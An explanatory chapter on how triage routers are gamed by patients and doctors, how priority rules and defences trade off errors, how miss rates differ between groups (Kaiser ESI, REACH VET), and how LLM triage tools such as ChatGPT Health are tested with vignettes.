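A router that gives some people faster access to a human also gives everyone else a reason to describe themselves the same way. Suppose 1,000 patients use a practice's online form, and 50 of them have a *red-flag symptom*, one that can mean a dangerous illness, such as crushing chest pain. All 50 tick the box for it. If 4% of the other 950 tick it too, the practice gets 88 flags, and 57% of them are real. If 20% do, it gets 240 flags, and 21% are real.

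A flagged patient's 21% chance of being a real case is still far above the 2% threshold used earlier for a practice that thinks a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, so with enough staff the practice should still escalate all 240. The harm comes when staff are short. If the doctors can see only 88 flagged patients and can't tell them apart, they will see all 50 real cases in the first scenario but only about 18 in the second. Anybody with a red-flag symptom who leaves the box blank will also wait behind 240 people instead of 88.

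Some patients who wrongly tick the box for chest pain are lying, but others are frightened or think that a sore rib counts. Their reasons don't change the length of the queue, but they matter when the practice decides how to prevent wrong answers, because a penalty might deter a liar but won't help someone who misread the question.

### Evidence from patients and customers

There is little evidence that patients deliberately mislead the systems that route them. In a London pilot of the company Babylon's symptom checker, focus groups warned that patients would game it, and further testing stopped. Babylon disputed the report. Focus groups can show that people have thought of gaming a tool, but not how many would do it.

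Rog, a GP in Cheshire, gives a more direct account in *Total triage as an antidote to selfish patients*. She writes that some patients at her practice answer follow-up questions by claiming red-flag symptoms they don't have. They expect an urgent GP appointment, but the practice directs them to an emergency department. Her account makes it likely that this happens, but she gives no counts and doesn't explain how the practice knew the symptoms were invented.

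There is much better evidence that people dislike having to get past a router at all. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, call this *gatekeeper aversion*. In their first experiment, 597 online participants chose repeatedly between two routes to a solution. On one route, they waited in line for an agent who always solved the problem. On the other, a first stage began immediately, but if it failed they had to wait for an agent. If every stage takes 20 seconds, the agent route takes 40 seconds. If the first stage succeeds three times in four, the other route takes 30 seconds on average, because participants spend 20 seconds on the first stage and have a one-in-four chance of spending another 40. Participants had to sit through three of their choices, so choosing the slower route could make them wait longer.

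Even when the two-stage route was faster, the share of participants who chose it was 10 to 70 percentage points lower than if they had cared only about time. Much of this gap was unrelated to chatbots. When the waits were certain and no chatbot was mentioned, participants chose the two-stage route in about 4.4 of every 11 decisions, compared with the 5.5 that would have minimised their time. Calling the first stage a chatbot reduced use of the route further only when the waits were longer.

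Outside the laboratory, the aversion may be reasonable. Kagan and his co-authors also asked 400 people about their recent experiences with customer service. The respondents reported that chatbots had solved their problem in 34% to 42% of cases, and human agents in 79% to 87%.

The experiments are strong evidence of a preference, but participants could lose a few minutes at most. The published version, *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, reports that people used the chatbot less when the stakes were higher, so patients might avoid one even more. Someone who dislikes the chatbot stage also has a motive to say whatever ends it, but participants had no opportunity to lie.

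### The American heart-transplant rules of 2018

The best measurements of how people respond to a priority rule come from American heart transplants, where doctors supply the information that decides a patient's place on the waiting list. In October 2018 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules, replaced three levels of priority with six. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* explains that the old top level included patients of very different urgency.

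The new rules used treatments as signs of how ill patients were. A balloon pump is a device that doctors thread into the aorta, where it inflates and deflates to help the heart. Patients with one who met certain other criteria went into status 2, the second-highest level. Stable patients with a long-term implanted pump went into status 4.

*Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* (Carmack, 2023), a briefing for OPTN's board, describes warnings from the public consultation in 2016. Commenters said hospitals would use balloon pumps to move patients up the list, because the pumps are easier to insert than some devices that earn a lower status. OPTN made the criteria stricter but left balloon pumps in status 2.

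If doctors had gone on treating patients as before, about 6% of new candidates would have entered the top two statuses, but more than 25% did. The change was widespread, with 91 of 96 transplant centres listing significantly more patients in those statuses than expected. According to Carmack, the share of patients on a balloon pump at the time of transplant rose from 13% to nearly 40%. *Use of exception status listing and related outcomes* (2023) found that doctors also used exceptions far more often. Exceptions let doctors list patients at a level whose standard criteria the patients don't meet.

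Researchers at the University of Michigan found that the use of some temporary pumps had risen as much as fivefold, and that men received them notably more often. The lead researcher, Jessica Golbus, said in the university's *Does the new heart transplant allocation policy encourage gaming by providers?* that this "may reflect gaming of the system".

There are also medical explanations. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* compares high-urgency patients before and after the change, excluding those on machines that take over the work of the heart and lungs. The later patients were sicker by several measures. The new rules were meant to favour sicker patients, and better technology may have kept alive some people who would previously have become too ill for a transplant. Fewer of the later patients died or deteriorated while waiting, and survival three years after transplant was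 similar in both groups.

However, changes in patients' need probably explain only a small part of the rise. The share of newly listed patients with severe impairment rose only from 49% to 53%. Between two periods with almost the same number of new patients, the number who qualified for the top two statuses with a balloon pump rose from 99 to 462. If only 99 patients in the later group had needed that priority, they would have made up just 21% of it, the same share as in the worse red-flag scenario.

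The strongest evidence is a change in death rates. When OPTN was planning the rules, the data showed that patients with balloon pumps died on the waiting list at rates comparable to other patients headed for status 2. By 2022, according to Carmack, their death rate was closer to that of status 3. Fast transplants can't easily explain the difference from other status 2 patients, who had the same priority. More likely, doctors were now giving balloon pumps to less urgent patients, which made the pump a weaker sign of urgency.

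None of this shows that doctors deceived anyone. Before 2018, stable patients with long-term pumps had the second-highest priority. *Complications and Status Upgrades among Adult Heart Transplant Candidates with Durable LVADs* notes that doctors implanted far fewer of these pumps once stable patients who had them were assigned status 4. A doctor could sincerely conclude that a temporary pump and a quick transplant had become the better plan for her patient, though the effect on everyone else on the list is the same whatever her motive.

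Treatment used to move a patient up the transplant list may also harm that patient. Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, warn that balloon pumps can reduce the blood supply to other organs and that longer use is associated with bleeding. A false tick on a form carries no such physical risk, so patients could game an online router with much less risk to themselves than when doctors game the transplant list for them.

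### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (2015), by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, treats this behaviour as a two-step game. The decision-maker first commits to a rule. Each person then sees the rule and changes their information if the benefit of a favourable decision outweighs the burden of the change. The decision-maker should therefore choose the rule that works best after people have responded to it.

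Suppose a practice wants to escalate every patient whose honest score would be 60 or more. Patients can raise their scores by exaggerating, but each extra point cancels a twentieth of the benefit of a same-day call, so they will exaggerate by up to 20 points. If the practice sets the threshold at 60, everyone with an honest score of at least 40 gets through. Raising the threshold to 80 limits escalation to the patients the practice intended.

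The paper shows that for a natural class of costs, a decision-maker can come arbitrarily close to the best possible result using only labelled examples. For costs in general, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, which means there is probably no efficient way to do this.

This solution depends on everyone exaggerating equally well. A patient who writes poor English, or doesn't know which words sound urgent, may gain only 10 points for the same effort. Others may refuse to exaggerate. The table gives the lowest honest score each kind of patient needs to reach a human.

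| Threshold | Exaggerates by up to 20 points | Exaggerates by up to 10 points | Never exaggerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| 70 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| 75 | 55 | 65 | 75 |
| 80 | 60 | 70 | 80 |

With the threshold at 75, the practice escalates skilled exaggerators who could have waited and leaves out people who needed help but were less skilled at exaggerating. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) proves that, in its model, the best rule always produces both errors when manipulation is harder for one group than for another. This holds even if the decision-maker knows how hard it is for each group, as long as one rule has to apply to everyone.

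Helping the disadvantaged group to compete can backfire. Hu and her co-authors found cases where a subsidy for that group led the decision-maker to adopt a new rule that improved its own decisions but left both groups worse off. A practice that coaches some patients to fill in the form and then raises its threshold could have the same effect.

A stricter rule also burdens people who do get through. With the threshold at 80, a patient with an honest score of 60 has to exaggerate by 20 points to get the help she needs. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) prove in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that anything the decision-maker gains by guarding against manipulation increases this kind of burden, and that the burden can fall hardest on disadvantaged groups. A practice that judges a stricter form only by its accuracy would miss this burden.

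### Competing for a fixed number of places

If the practice has 45 slots, a patient who gets one by exaggerating displaces someone else. Liu, Garg and Borgs (2022) study this kind of competition in *Strategic ranking*, using college admissions as their main example. Each applicant chooses how much effort to make, and places then go to applicants according to their resulting rank.

They prove that if raising a score is equally hard for everybody, each person's chance of a place is the same as if nobody had made any effort. At the practice, if all 200 patients add 20 points to their scores, the same 45 get the slots. The exaggeration achieves nothing, but any patient who stops alone will drop down the list. If one group gets less from the same effort, its members rank below equally qualified people in the other group.

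One remedy is to allocate places partly at random. If ρ is the share of applicants who can have a place and everyone above rank c enters a lottery, each of them gets a place with probability ρ / (1 − c). The practice can see 22.5% of its patients, so a lottery among the top 45%, or 90 patients, would give each a 50% chance. People would then gain less by exaggerating to get into the top 45%. Liu, Garg and Borgs show that more randomness reduces the gap in welfare between equally able applicants from the advantaged and disadvantaged groups, where both have a chance of admission. In many versions of their model, it also gives the disadvantaged group more places.

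A lottery could do much more harm at a practice than at a college, which loses only a little by admitting weaker students. If all 20 urgent patients were in the top 90, the lottery would leave about 10 of them without a slot, compared with two under the original threshold. A safer version would guarantee slots for the 35 highest-scoring patients and draw lots among the next 20 for the remaining 10. That makes sense only if the practice can't reliably rank those 20.

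The case for less competition is in one respect stronger in triage than in the model. In the model, the college values applicants' effort because studying raises their scores, but a practice gets nothing useful from patients' efforts to sound sicker.

### Defences and the honest people they can block

A router can give more weight to signals that patients can't easily change, such as a measured oxygen level. OPTN responded similarly to the balloon-pump problem. Carmack describes a proposal under which hospitals would have to show that drugs to strengthen the heartbeat had failed before a patient on a pump could qualify for status 2. To keep the patient in that status, they would have to show every 14 days that they had tried and failed to wean the patient off the pump. OPTN also applied the test to similar devices so that doctors couldn't just switch pumps, but it left out devices that need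 major surgery because few doctors would implant one just to gain priority.

Between 65% and 83% of the patients who had qualified with a balloon pump over three years would have failed the new test. Doctors had less reason to try the drugs, or to record them, when the rules didn't require it, so these failures aren't necessarily evidence of gaming under the old test. Because some patients can't safely take the drugs or wait for them to fail, the proposal exempted emergencies and, after public comment, patients in whom the drugs caused a dangerous heart rhythm. OPTN's board approved it on 4 December 2023 (OPTN, *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements*, 2023). Anagnostides and colleagues argued in 2026 that the system still left too much room for gaming with devices.

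If an online form requires evidence that is harder to fake, such as a reading from a home oxygen monitor, it can exclude people who don't have the device. They may be just as breathless as patients who do. Medical records are also hard to fake, but they contain less about people who have had trouble getting care, as seen earlier with cost-based risk scores.

In the scenario with 240 flags, a nurse could check each one by phoning the patient for five minutes. If she identified 80% of the 190 false flags and wrongly downgraded 4% of the 50 real ones, 86 patients would remain, 48 of them with a real red-flag symptom. The share with a real symptom would rise from 21% to 56%, but the calls would take 20 hours and two patients who needed urgent help would lose their priority. Those two are likely to be people who explain themselves badly on the phone. An interpreter, or a rule that the nurse can't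 downgrade someone she doesn't understand, would help protect them.

Patients can't tailor their answers to get a call if they don't know the criteria. But those who write often, or who have a friend working at the practice, will learn the criteria anyway. Hiding the criteria can also lead an honest patient to leave out an important detail because she doesn't know it matters. For example, a woman who blames her tight chest on gardening may not mention the tightness.

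People who make decisions in private can also abuse their discretion. The regional organisations that distribute donated organs may skip the official order when an organ is at risk of going to waste, but Anagnostides and colleagues describe the threshold for doing so as opaque and subjective. By 2023, about 19% of all organ allocations were out of sequence, and these mostly favoured certain groups, typically richer patients. A practice can explain what information it needs on its form without publishing how it scores each answer.

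Random audits can deter false claims even if the auditor checks only a few. If the auditor checks 5% of claims and always detects the false ones among them, the penalty must be more than 20 times the gain from cheating. Anagnostides and colleagues recommend random audits for transplant centres, with a penalty when a review board finds no clinical justification for a device. They also report that out-of-sequence allocations fell from 20% in 2024 to 9% by early 2026, after federal scrutiny began. The fall is encouraging, but the figures don't show whether every avoided exception was improper.

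Penalties work much better for hospitals than for patients. A hospital makes many claims and keeps records that an auditor can inspect, but a patient with chest pain may turn out to have indigestion without having lied. If a practice punished her by making her wait longer next time, she might say nothing when she had a heart attack. Sending everyone who reports a red flag to an emergency department, as Rog's practice does, works as a mild penalty for those who wanted a GP, but the emergency department then has to check them.

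If a practice guarantees that every patient can speak to a person within a day, exaggerating gains patients only a shorter wait. In the earlier example, if the value of escalation were halved, the most that skilled patients exaggerate would fall from 20 points to 10. However, the practice needs enough staff to keep the promise, and if the guaranteed route were as fast as escalation, everybody would use it.

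A chatbot's operator could similarly promise customers a shorter wait for an agent if the chatbot fails to solve their problem. Kagan and colleagues estimated that if those customers waited 10% less than people who had skipped the chatbot, more people would try it, and staffing costs could fall by up to 11.5% to 14.7%, depending on how capable the chatbot was. Telling people the average total wait on each route also made them more willing to use the chatbot when waits were long. The estimates assume that customers don't make the chatbot fail on purpose, though a larger reduction in their wait would give them a reason to try.

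### Patients who play down their symptoms

Other patients understate how ill they are. Rog writes that some patients don't like to bother anyone and may be playing down serious symptoms, and that her practice's triage system helps staff to spot them. Software may miss these patients if it simply accepts what they say. In tests with written cases, minimising symptoms affected the advice given by ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot.

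Defences against exaggeration can make things worse for patients who understate their symptoms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a red-flag symptom, but 5 of them describe it as "a bit of discomfort" and leave the box for it blank. If 20% of the other 950 tick the box, the practice gets 235 flags instead of 240, and checking those won't find any of the five. If the practice then discounts every patient's account to counter gaming, the five patients' scores will fall further. A follow-up question about what a patient can no longer do, such as climbing the stairs, might reveal the problem without requiring the patient to call it serious.

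A practice should therefore measure both kinds of error before adding a defence. Clinicians could record whether each red flag was real, so that managers would notice if the share of real ones fell from 57% towards 21%. The random checks suggested earlier for the slow list would show how many patients had understated their symptoms. If those checks found more serious illness after the practice tightened its form, the new form would probably be keeping out people who needed help.

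## Whether the router misses some groups more often

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. A router's *miss rate* is the share of urgent cases that it fails to escalate. Suppose a practice's router misses 10% of urgent messages from native English speakers and 40% of those from other patients. If native speakers send 90% of the urgent messages, the overall miss rate is 13%, and a manager who saw only that figure would not know that the router does much worse for the other patients.

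### Three tests that can conflict

One test of fairness is whether the miss rate is the same in every group, so that people in equal need have an equal chance of reaching a human. Another is whether the scores are calibrated within each group. If 20% of the men who score 20% turn out to be urgent, then 20% of the women with that score should too. A third test is whether the router escalates the same share of each group.

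When one group needs more help than another, these tests conflict. Suppose a service has 1,000 older patients, 200 of them urgent, and 1,000 younger patients, 100 of them urgent. A perfect router with 300 slots would find every urgent case, but it would give older patients twice as many slots as younger ones. If the service gave each group 150 slots, it would miss 50 urgent older patients and see 50 younger ones who could have waited.

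Because a real router makes mistakes, equal miss rates can also conflict with calibration. Suppose the router gives every patient a risk of either 55% or 5%, these risks are exactly right in both groups, and the service escalates everyone at 55%.

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Score 55% (escalated) | 300, of whom 165 urgent | 100, of whom 55 urgent |
| Score 5% (not escalated) | 700, of whom 35 urgent | 900, of whom 45 urgent |
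| Miss rate | 17.5% | 45% |
| Share of non-urgent patients escalated | 17% | 5% |

The router misses urgent younger patients far more often than urgent older ones, although it treats people with the same risk identically. So many younger patients have low risk scores that the small fraction of them who are urgent make up nearly half of the group's urgent cases. To equalise the miss rates with the same 400 slots, the service would have to pass over older patients with a 55% risk to see younger ones with a 5% risk. A better model would narrow the gap, but calibrated scores and a single threshold will usually produce unequal miss rates when the groups' needs differ.

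### The cost of equal miss rates

Miss rates can also differ when two groups have the same level of need. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each have 100 urgent cases, but the second group's records are thinner, so the router can identify fewer of its urgent cases with high certainty. The router's scores are again exactly right.

| Score | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100, of whom 70 urgent | 70, of whom 49 urgent |
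| 20% | 100, of whom 20 urgent | 130, of whom 26 urgent |
| 10% | 100, of whom 10 urgent | 250, of whom 25 urgent |
| 0% | 700, none urgent | 550, none urgent |

With 400 slots and a threshold of 15%, the service escalates 200 people from each group. It finds 90 urgent cases in the first group and 75 in the second. The router is calibrated and divides attention equally, but it is two and a half times as likely to miss an urgent patient in the second group as one in the first.

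To equalise the miss rates without adding slots, the service could take 50 slots from first-group patients who score 20% and give them to second-group patients who score 10%. It would then find 10 fewer urgent patients in the first group and 5 more in the second, which would leave 80 found in each. The total found would fall from 165 to 160.

People may disagree about whether that is worth it. A first-group patient with a 20% risk could fairly ask why someone with half her risk went ahead of her. A second-group patient could answer that her score is low only because nobody wrote down her illnesses. People who care mainly about the total will keep the single threshold, while people who blame the service for the incomplete records may accept a lower total.

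Extra capacity makes the choice easier. If the service gained 150 slots, the next patients in line in both groups would have a 10% risk, so giving all the new slots to the second group would find 15 more urgent cases, as many as any other use of the slots would. Both groups would then have a miss rate of 10%.

A service also needs enough cases to tell whether a gap is real. With 100 urgent cases in each group, the 15-point gap is uncertain by about 10 points either way. With 20 in each, the same rates would mean 2 misses in one group and 5 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A single GP practice would have to collect cases for months or pool them with other practices.

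### Unequal errors in human triage

Human triage, the baseline for any AI router, also misjudges some groups more often than others. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) examined 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in northern California from 2016 to 2020. They compared the level the nurse assigned, from I (most urgent) to V, with the care the patient then received. A level III patient who later needed a critical intervention, such as mechanical help with breathing, counted as under-triaged. One who used fewer than two kinds of resource, such as blood tests or X-rays, counted as over-triaged.

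By this standard, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of visits, the figure mentioned earlier, and over-triaged 28.9%. But among patients who needed one of the more critical interventions, nurses put only 65.9% in the top two levels, a miss rate of about 34%. The counts in the paper give these rates for different groups:

| Patients | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.0% | 34.6% |
| Hispanic | 3.3% | 31.0% |
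| Asian | 3.1% | 27.8% |
| White | 3.1% | 26.0% |
| Men | 3.7% | 29.7% |
| Women | 3.0% | 28.3% |

Some of these differences could come from age, illness or the hospital a patient went to. After adjusting for such factors, Sax and colleagues found that Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than White patients and a 4.6% higher risk of over-triage. Women's risk of under-triage was 19% lower than men's. In the largest gap they report, Black men had a 41% higher risk of under-triage than White women.

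The table divides by all visits rather than by urgent ones, so these differences are not quite differences in miss rates. The reference standard also treats the care a patient received as the care she needed. If doctors ordered fewer tests for Black patients than for other patients with the same illness, some correctly triaged Black patients would count as over-triaged, and some under-triage would not show up. The true racial gap in under-triage could therefore be larger than the measured one.

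Under-triage rates also varied threefold between the 21 departments. A health system that wants to miss fewer patients might do well to start with the departments with the highest rates, whether or not it uses AI. The results cover only version 4 of the index, and the version released in 2023 has new guidance on bias.

Comparing an AI router with this baseline requires looking at both each group's miss rate and the gap between groups. Suppose nurses miss 32% of urgent White patients and 36% of urgent Black patients, while a router would miss 20% and 28%. The gap would double from 4 points to 8, but both groups would be safer. Rejecting the router to keep the gap small would harm Black patients as well as White ones, though the hospital should still try to find out why the router helps Black patients less.

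Researchers don't yet know whether routers in real use would miss some groups more often. The equity findings in the review by Ashour and colleagues were projections that depended on assumptions, not observed outcomes. Ashour's team calls for checking calibration within subgroups before routine use. Studies of triage tools in primary care have rarely analysed subgroups.

### REACH VET and veterans at risk of suicide

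The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has used a router called REACH VET nationwide since 2017 to pick people for outreach. Every month a model scores the health records of everyone who has used VA health care in the previous two years and flags the 0.1% with the highest predicted suicide risk at each facility. That came to about 6,700 veterans a month, according to Government Executive's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024). A coordinator sends each name to a clinician, who reviews the veteran's care and gets in touch. By September 2021, staff were attempting to reach 99% of the people flagged, according to McCarthy's *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*.

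Because the cut-off is local, each facility gets attention in proportion to its size. A veteran at a facility with many high-risk patients can miss out with a score that would have qualified him elsewhere.

McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, studied whether the outreach helped. To allow for regression to the mean, they compared flagged veterans with those just below the cut-off, and compared both groups with similar veterans from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed.

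The share of flagged veterans with a documented suicide attempt was 10 percentage points lower in the six months after flagging than in the six months before. In the earlier period, it fell by 7 points among people the model would have flagged. Among people just below the cut-off, it fell by 4 points during the programme and 3 points in the earlier period. The estimated programme effect is therefore (10 − 4) − (7 − 3), or 2 points. Adjusting for age and sex raised the estimate to 5 points, which is an oddly large change for two such basic variables, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Closer attention may also have led staff to record more attempts, which would hide part of any benefit.

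The evaluation found no significant effect on deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) followed more people for longer in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* and got the same result. They estimated an 8% lower risk of suicide at 24 months, with a confidence interval from 32% lower to 24% higher. They would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over a year. There is some evidence that the programme prevents attempts and none that it prevents deaths, though it could be saving some lives that these studies were too small to detect.

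#### The charge of favouring white men

In 2024 the Fuller Project, a non-profit newsroom, found that the VA's suicide prevention model raised the scores of men who were divorced or widowed but had no equivalent for women. The model also left out sexual trauma during military service, which about one in three women and one in 50 men report to the VA. The investigation appears in The Markup as *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help*. Matthew Miller, the VA's head of suicide prevention, replied that the agency had considered sexual trauma but that it was not among the strongest predictors. Being a man, and especially a White man, predicted suicide better. A VA official told Government Executive that the tool prioritises only the people at highest risk, though being male "does have a positive value" in the model.

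The two sides were partly applying different tests. Male veterans die by suicide at a higher rate than female veterans, so a calibrated model should give men higher scores on average, and equal shares of attention would be a poor target. Women were 7% of the veterans flagged in the 2021 evaluation and, by The Markup's figures, are about 9% of the people the VA serves. That difference isn't large given women's lower suicide rate.

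But a calibrated model could still miss a larger share of women in danger than of men in danger. Checking this requires the miss rate for each sex, and the VA declined to give the Fuller Project data on who was flagged.

A model could plausibly miss women more often without anyone intending it. Among 1,000 VA patients, about 90 would be women, and 30 of those women and 18 of the 910 men would have reported sexual trauma. A developer who picks 61 variables for their overall accuracy may drop one that applies to only 48 people in 1,000, even if it is very useful for identifying which women are at risk. Women's risk was also changing, with the suicide rate among female veterans rising by 24.1% from 2020 to 2021, compared with 6.3% among male veterans.

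*Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET* found that the model missed 98.1% of suicide deaths overall but 82.4% of those among veterans involved with the criminal legal system, who have one of the highest suicide rates among VA patients. As with the older patients in the first example, the group in greater need had the lower miss rate.

Ronald Kessler, who refined the model, says in Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* that the top 0.1% of veterans by predicted risk account for 2% to 3% of VA suicides. Even if the model missed men and women at the same rate, it would still miss nearly everyone of either sex who goes on to die by suicide. Kessler thinks that applying a different model to veterans recently in hospital would find three times as many of these people for the same money.

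#### The revised model

The VA began using REACH VET 2.0 in June 2025, according to McCarthy. VA officials confirmed to Congress that it adds military sexual trauma and partner violence as risk factors, according to Government Executive's *AI-based suicide prevention efforts at VA always have human involvement, official says* (2025). *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* reports that it also drops race and ethnicity. If White veterans do have a higher risk than others with otherwise similar records, dropping race would make the scores too low for them and too high for the others, unless other variables carry the same information. The VA may have accepted slightly worse calibration in return for more equal shares.

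Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes a study that evaluated the new model's predictions, using records of more than 7 million veterans from 2016 to 2019 and 650 predictors. The new model identified more cases and had "equitable performance across demographic groups", though the summary doesn't specify the measure of fairness. Both evaluations of attempts and deaths that McCarthy lists cover the original programme. It is still unknown whether outreach helps the women whom only the new model flags.

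### How a router comes to miss one group more

Routers may make more errors with people who have thinner records. After adjustment, patients who were not members of Kaiser's health plan had a 15% higher risk of under-triage and a 10% higher risk of over-triage than members. This may be partly because Kaiser usually had no score for their past illnesses. An outreach model can't flag people who have no records. According to Government Executive, 49.6% of veterans who died by suicide in 2022 had not received VA health care or benefits.

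A record can also be incomplete on one subject. Anonymous surveys suggest that more than two in three women veterans have experienced military sexual trauma, about twice the share who report it to the VA. Adding this trauma as a variable therefore helps women who have told a clinician, but a woman who has told nobody is scored as if it never happened.

**Language and self-description.** Routers that read messages depend on how patients describe themselves. Basu argues that such systems can be good at spotting a likely heart attack but fail a woman who says only that she is "just off". Kaiser patients whose first language was not English had a 5% lower risk of under-triage, even though they may find it harder to describe their symptoms. Nurses may have taken extra care with these patients, and an online form would lack that safeguard unless its designers added one.

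A language model can also give different answers to the same words depending on who writes them. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models an identical description of a persistent headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, changing only the patient's age and sex. The table shows the share of answers that sent young patients to an emergency department.

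| Model | Young women | Young men |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7% | 66.7% |

The gap disappeared at age 65. For young women, the models tended to attribute the symptoms to a kind of raised pressure in the skull that mostly affects women of childbearing age, and recommended an ordinary appointment. For men, they included a brain tumour among the possible causes. They rated the symptoms about equally severe in both sexes.

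Wong concludes that triage systems should separate urgency from the likelihood of each diagnosis. That goes too far if it means ignoring age and sex, since chest pain is more worrying at 65 than at 25. But a likely diagnosis shouldn't lower a patient's urgency much when a more dangerous one is still possible. The test used a single set of symptoms, so it can't show how often women are under-triaged across all complaints. The bias is also the opposite of the overall pattern at Kaiser, where nurses under-triaged men more.

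**Past decisions as labels.** Suppose nurses marked 80 of 100 urgent patients in one group as urgent and 70 of 100 in another. A router that learned to copy the nurses perfectly would miss 20 urgent patients in the first group and 30 in the second. A test against the nurses' decisions would show no unfairness, because the router would agree with them every time. UT Southwestern Medical Center's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) warns that AI tools in emergency triage may be susceptible to the same stigmas as human assessments.

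Using a later event as the label avoids copying the nurses, but the choice of event matters, as it did when predicted cost stood in for illness. *Predicting firearm suicide among US Army veterans transitioning from active service* (2026) compared a model that predicts all suicides with one that predicts only firearm suicides. The general model predicted firearm suicides better at the highest threshold, and the firearm model did better at lower thresholds. The firearm model was fairer by sex and race at every threshold.

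**Deferral rules.** A router that asks a nurse whenever it is unsure will ask more often about people whose records contain little information. In the example of two groups with equal need, suppose the router decides the cases that score 70% or 0% itself and sends those that score 10% or 20% to a nurse. She gets 200 people from the first group and 380 from the second. If she recognises 90% of the urgent cases she sees in each group, the service finds 97 urgent cases in the first group and about 95 in the second, so the gap shrinks from 15 to about 2.

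If she recognises only 60% of those in the second group, perhaps because she has no interpreter, the service finds about 80 in that group. A long queue for the nurse would also delay the second group more, even if she judged everyone equally well. A practice should therefore compare final decisions and waiting times across groups, not just the router's answers.

### When attention is a burden

The harm discussed so far comes from being missed, but a child-protection investigation can itself harm a family, because strangers question the children, inspect the home and may take a child away.

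The first table can also describe this case. Suppose its two columns are two groups of families reported to a hotline, "urgent" means that a child is in danger, and the agency investigates every family that scores 55%. If the service only helped people, only the second group would have a complaint, because the router misses 45% of its urgent cases. Here the first group has one too, because the agency investigates 17% of its families in which no child is in danger, compared with 5% in the second group. Someone who checked only miss rates would conclude that the first group was doing well.

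A clinic can reduce an unfair gap by offering more appointments to the group it misses, and patients who didn't need one lose little. An agency that investigates families could make the burden more equal by investigating more families in the less burdened group, but it would then investigate more innocent people. A long record can also put a family at a disadvantage by raising its score, and a family that relies on public clinics and benefits may leave more data for a model to use than one that pays for private help.

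A child protection agency needs to compare groups on both the share of endangered children it misses and the share of safe families it investigates, because an investigation that burdens the parents may save the child. The agency also needs to decide how large an increase in one it would accept to reduce the other. A referral to the police over something a person wrote to a chatbot needs the same two checks.

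REACH VET is more like the clinic, since staff call to offer help. But veterans also learn from the call that the VA has identified them as at higher risk of suicide, which they may find intrusive or frightening. The VA could ask the veterans it reaches whether they were glad of the call, and compare both their answers and the miss rates by sex and race.

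## Testing with written cases and clinicians' judgements

The easiest way to measure a router's errors is to give it written cases, or *vignettes*, whose urgency clinicians have already agreed on. Testers don't have to wait for patients' outcomes, and a dangerous mistake during the test harms nobody. They count under-triage and over-triage separately.

Suppose the GP practice writes 40 cases, 20 urgent and 20 that can wait. Its router escalates 18 of the urgent ones and 3 of the others, which gives the same sensitivity (90%) and specificity (85%) as on the day with 200 messages. In the test, 86% of the escalated cases are urgent, compared with only 40% on the real day, because most real patients can wait. The mix of cases affects overall accuracy too. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models averaged 89%, but half of the 50 cases needed emergency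 care, so a program that sent everybody to hospital would have scored 50%.

Twenty urgent cases are also too few for a precise estimate. Two misses in 20 are compatible with a true miss rate from about 1% to 32%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% would take 59 urgent cases with no misses.

### The ChatGPT Health study

In the best-known test of this kind, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) evaluated OpenAI's health chatbot within days of its launch in January 2026. They used 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Each scenario had one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as vital signs or laboratory results.

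Three doctors independently placed the resulting 60 cases on a four-level scale, and they agreed closely. The levels were: stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to an emergency department now. Half of the cases had one right answer, and the other half, the "edge cases", had two acceptable neighbouring levels. The researchers then varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms. This produced 16 variations of each case and 960 responses.

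ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies (52%), each time advising them to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In its explanation for an asthma case, it described slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early warning sign but discounted the danger because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

ChatGPT Health also over-triaged nearly 65% of non-urgent cases, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). This figure is less certain, because a breakdown of the same responses in the researchers' reply to reviewers seems to imply a rate of about 35%.

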